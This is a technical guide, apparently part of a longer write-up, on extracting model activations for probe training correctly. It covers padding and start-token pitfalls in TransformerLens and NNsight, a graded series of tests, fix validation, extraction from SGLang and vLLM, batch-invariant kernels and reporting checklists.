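TransformerLens is a library for inspecting and editing a model's internals. Version 3, released in 2026, recommends a new class called `TransformerBridge` for loading models. What it does about padding depends on the input:

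- Given a list of several strings, it pads on the left unless told otherwise, builds the attention mask and computes order positions.
- Given an array of token numbers, it adds neither a mask nor position ids.

The second case is easy to run into. The TransformerLens documentation page *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module* explains that `to_tokens()` pads on the tokenizer's default side. If a script calls this function first and then passes the tokens to a causal model, right padding does no harm, but left padding is visible to the text tokens. The same script could therefore work for GPT-2, whose tokenizer pads on the right, and fail for Gemma 2, whose tokenizer pads on the left.

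TransformerLens puts a start token in front of every text by default, even for models trained without one, so a token index computed in a plain Transformers script can be off by one. The library builds the attention mask from the model's default start-token setting, not the value passed in that call. Anyone who turns the start token off for one call should therefore print the mask, especially for GPT-2, which often uses the same token for start and padding.

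Activations from `TransformerBridge` match those from Transformers by default. The older class, `HookedTransformer`, rewrites the weights when it loads a model. This changes the activations but not the predictions, so a probe trained with one class may not work with the other.

NNsight, another library of this kind, loads GPT-2 in its quick-reference example without setting a padding side. A script based on that example uses whichever side the tokenizer was loaded with, which `print(model.tokenizer.padding_side)` shows. In all three tools, setting the side explicitly is safer than relying on the default.

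### A sequence of tests

The tests below start with the one that needs the least compute. Several use Khatri's measure of the relative distance between two activations. The sample should include the shortest prompts, which get the most padding, and prompts from every class.

If a random sample of n prompts contains no errors, up to about 3/n of the dataset could still be affected (at 95% confidence), so it takes about 300 error-free prompts to rule out an error rate above 1%. If a fault affects whole batches, n is the number of batches sampled.

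1. Print the token at the index being read, with a few tokens on either side. Decode it from the token numbers in the batch, not from the original text, so that padding and doubled start tokens are visible.

2. Compare padded with unpadded activations in fp32, at an early, a middle and a late layer. Both runs should use the same attention implementation, because switching from the default to the "eager" version alone causes differences of about 0.001 in fp32, according to TransformerLens. With that fixed, the distance should be tiny. The median fp32 distance between batch sizes in Khatri's study was at most 0.0000005, so a distance of 0.01 is not rounding.

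3. Repeat the comparison in the working format, usually bf16, and judge the result against a second comparison in which only the batch size changes. If padding moves the activations by 0.012 and a new batch size moves them by 0.010, rounding explains both. If padding moves them by 0.1, something is wrong. Look at the worst prompts as well as the median, which can hide a fault that affects a few batches.

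4. Vary the amount of padding. Add from 0 to 40 pad tokens in steps of one, then try a few much larger amounts. The Gemma 4 fault appeared at only one width in 32, so a test of three or four widths would probably have missed it. Some prompts should also be longer than 256 tokens, because the Zamba2 fault affected only positions after the first 256.

5. Mix the classes before forming batches, so that the batch shape can't reveal the label. Then extract everything twice with different shuffles. Train the probe on one extraction and test it on held-out prompts from the other. Accuracy should be about the same as within a single extraction.

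6. Train a probe to predict the padding. Assign each prompt at random to one of two padded widths and see whether a probe can tell which one it had. With 500 test prompts, accuracy above about 55% is unlikely to be chance.

An early layer is useful in the second test because activations there mostly reflect the token itself. After the third layer, Khatri found that rounding produced distances of around 0.003, while runs processing different tokens were about 1 apart. A distance near 1 therefore suggests a wrong column. A smaller distance still far above rounding suggests shifted positions or visible padding.

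If the model is too large to run in fp32, running a smaller model from the same family will test most of the same code. It won't reveal faults that occur only at the larger model's array sizes, so the bf16 comparison is still necessary.

The last test needs random assignment because the number of pad tokens normally depends on the prompt's length, which correct activations can also encode. Without random assignment, a probe could predict the pad count even when the extraction has no errors. If the probe succeeds in bf16 but fails in fp32, rounding is the likely cause.

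The same approach can test whether activations carry traces of a particular batch. A researcher can assign prompts to batches at random, train a probe to identify the batch from the activations of some of the prompts in each, and test it on the rest. This needs large batches, since a probe can't learn much from a dozen examples per batch.

### Checking a fix

A fix needs a test of its own. Kasa and colleagues require three things:

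- The effect disappears.
- The predictions stay accurate and varied.
- A deliberately broken version still shows the effect in the same test.

The second condition rules out fixes like the change of position ids that left some GPT-2 models giving every text the same label. A fix changes the activations, so a probe has to be retrained before its accuracy is meaningful. Even then, lower accuracy doesn't prove that the fix failed, because the artifact may have inflated the earlier result. It is better to compare the retrained probe with one trained on activations from unpadded prompts. The two should have the same accuracy and predict each label about equally often.

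The third condition guards against a test that can't detect errors, for example because both runs accidentally used the same padded width. The broken version has to contain an error that affects the model being tested. Using column positions is a valid control for GPT-2 but not for Llama, where the shift cancels. Leaving out the mask is a valid control with left padding, but not with right padding in a causal model. Reading the last column of a right-padded batch works as a control for any model, although it tests only the index.

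### Extracting from serving engines

A serving engine is a program that runs a model efficiently for many users. Researchers may want to extract activations from one because the model is very large or because the finished probe will run in the engine. The engine groups requests as they arrive, so researchers usually don't control the batch shape. Caching can also cause activations to be lost.

*SWE-Pruner Pro* reports such a fault in SGLang 0.5.10, in addition to the two described earlier. SGLang caches the keys and values of earlier prompts to avoid reprocessing a shared beginning, but it doesn't cache the activations. When a new prompt began with cached text, SGLang returned activations only for the rest of the prompt, with no error message.

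Suppose every prompt in a dataset begins with the same 1,000-token instruction. The first request would return activations for the whole prompt, but later requests would return them only for the part after the instruction. The last activation would still belong to the last token, but an average would leave out the instruction, and a stored index would point 1,000 tokens too far along. The researchers' fix lets the caller specify the first position whose activation is needed, and SGLang then recomputes all activations from that position onward.

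They checked the patches for the other two faults on 48 prompts of up to 24,000 tokens, using Transformers as the reference. SGLang returned the right number of activations for 1 prompt before the patches and for all 48 afterwards. Counting the returned vectors takes very little compute, and here it would have exposed nearly every failure.

The activation values matched less closely than the counts. The cosine similarity between the two programs' activations for the same token had a median of 0.997, a mean of 0.983, and a minimum of 0.33. The researchers attribute the low similarities to bf16 rounding in different kernels.

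That explanation is possible but needs more evidence. For vectors of equal length, a cosine of 0.997 corresponds to a relative distance of about 0.08, roughly six times the largest median that Khatri measured for a change of batch size in bf16. A cosine of 0.33 corresponds to a distance of about 1.2, as one would expect from two different tokens. However, both language models in *SWE-Pruner Pro* are mixture-of-experts models, in which a rounding error can send a token to a different expert. Running the reference at two batch sizes would show whether rounding alone produces such outliers.

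vLLM, another widely used engine, now has built-in support. vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction* describes how to choose the layers and save the activations for each request to a file. The file also contains the token numbers, which makes it easy to print the token at a given index. By default it covers only the prompt, but an option adds the generated tokens.

Schmitt-Ulms explains vLLM's extraction design, introduced in version 0.18.0, in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*. vLLM stores activations in the same kind of memory as the keys and values, so the cached beginning of a prompt should keep its activations too. This avoids the problem in SGLang. Schmitt-Ulms also lists chunked processing of long prompts as a supported feature, but the current documentation requires users to turn it off for extraction, which is the safer choice.

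vLLM saves the final layer's output before the model's last normalisation step, while Transformers normally returns it afterwards, so the two sets of vectors will differ even if both programs work correctly. Schmitt-Ulms warns more generally that small mismatches between the two programs can cause bugs, so the training activations should come from the engine that will run the probe.

File size can also be a problem. Schmitt-Ulms calculates that four layers of Qwen3-8B activations for an 8,000-token prompt take up 268 MB in fp16. A last-token probe needs only about 33 kB of that. A separate tool, *vLLM Hook*, can return just the last token's activations, and its developers report that the time this takes doesn't grow with prompt length.

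In the SGLang study, sending activations as text took 1 to 3 GB for a 16,000-token prompt, compared with 85 MiB in a binary fp16 format. But converting to fp16 is risky for models like Gemma 3, whose activations can overflow.

### When batch-invariant kernels are worth the cost

When Kasa and colleagues used batch-invariant kernels for the linear layers and two other operations, the results for all 64 test texts were bit-identical across batch sizes, in both fp32 and bf16. The kernels added almost no time at batch size 1, but runs with large batches took about 1.3 to 1.5 times as long.

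Switching to batch-invariant kernels causes a one-time change in the computed values. At the same batch size in bf16, the standard and batch-invariant versions differed by up to 0.219 in a logit and disagreed on 2 of 64 labels. A probe should therefore be trained on activations from the kernels it will run with. Unless patched, the batch-invariant kernels the study tested multiply fp32 values at reduced precision, so they are a poor choice for the fp32 reference run.

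The extra time is rarely worthwhile for a probe on a fixed set of prompts, because changing the batch size flips few labels. The kernels make more sense when somebody has to reproduce individual decisions exactly, as in an audit, or when the probe reads text that the model is generating.

Khatri suggests two options for generated text. One is to run the finished text through the model again in a fixed configuration and probe those activations. The same text then always gets the same verdict, although the model may still generate different text next time. The other is to accept the variation and measure the flip rate under the conditions in which the probe will run.

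Another option is to recompute only the doubtful cases. Kasa and colleagues ran a GPT-2 classifier in bf16 with 32 texts per batch, then reran its least confident predictions one at a time in fp32. Rerunning 22% of 1,274 texts caught all 44 labels that differed between the two. For decisions based on a fixed threshold of 80%, rerunning 4% caught 18 of 21 changes. They had few examples for choosing the cut-offs, so these rates are uncertain. Single fp32 runs are also slow, so this method isn't necessarily faster than using batch-invariant kernels.

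### What a paper should report

Most of the details that readers need fit into a short paragraph. Balogh, for instance, covers the choice of token in one sentence. A paper that trains probes on batched activations should give:

- the model, the software and its version, the GPU, and the attention implementation;
- the number format of the model and of the stored activations;
- the layer, how the layers are numbered, and whether the final normalisation has been applied;
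- the token position, with the actual token shown for one example prompt, and any chat format or start token;
- the padding side, the rule for the padded width, and how position ids are assigned;
- the batch size, and whether each batch contained a mix of classes;
- the distance between padded and unpadded activations, with the distance between two batch sizes for comparison;
- the flip rate as well as the accuracy, if the probe will run in a different configuration from the one used in training.
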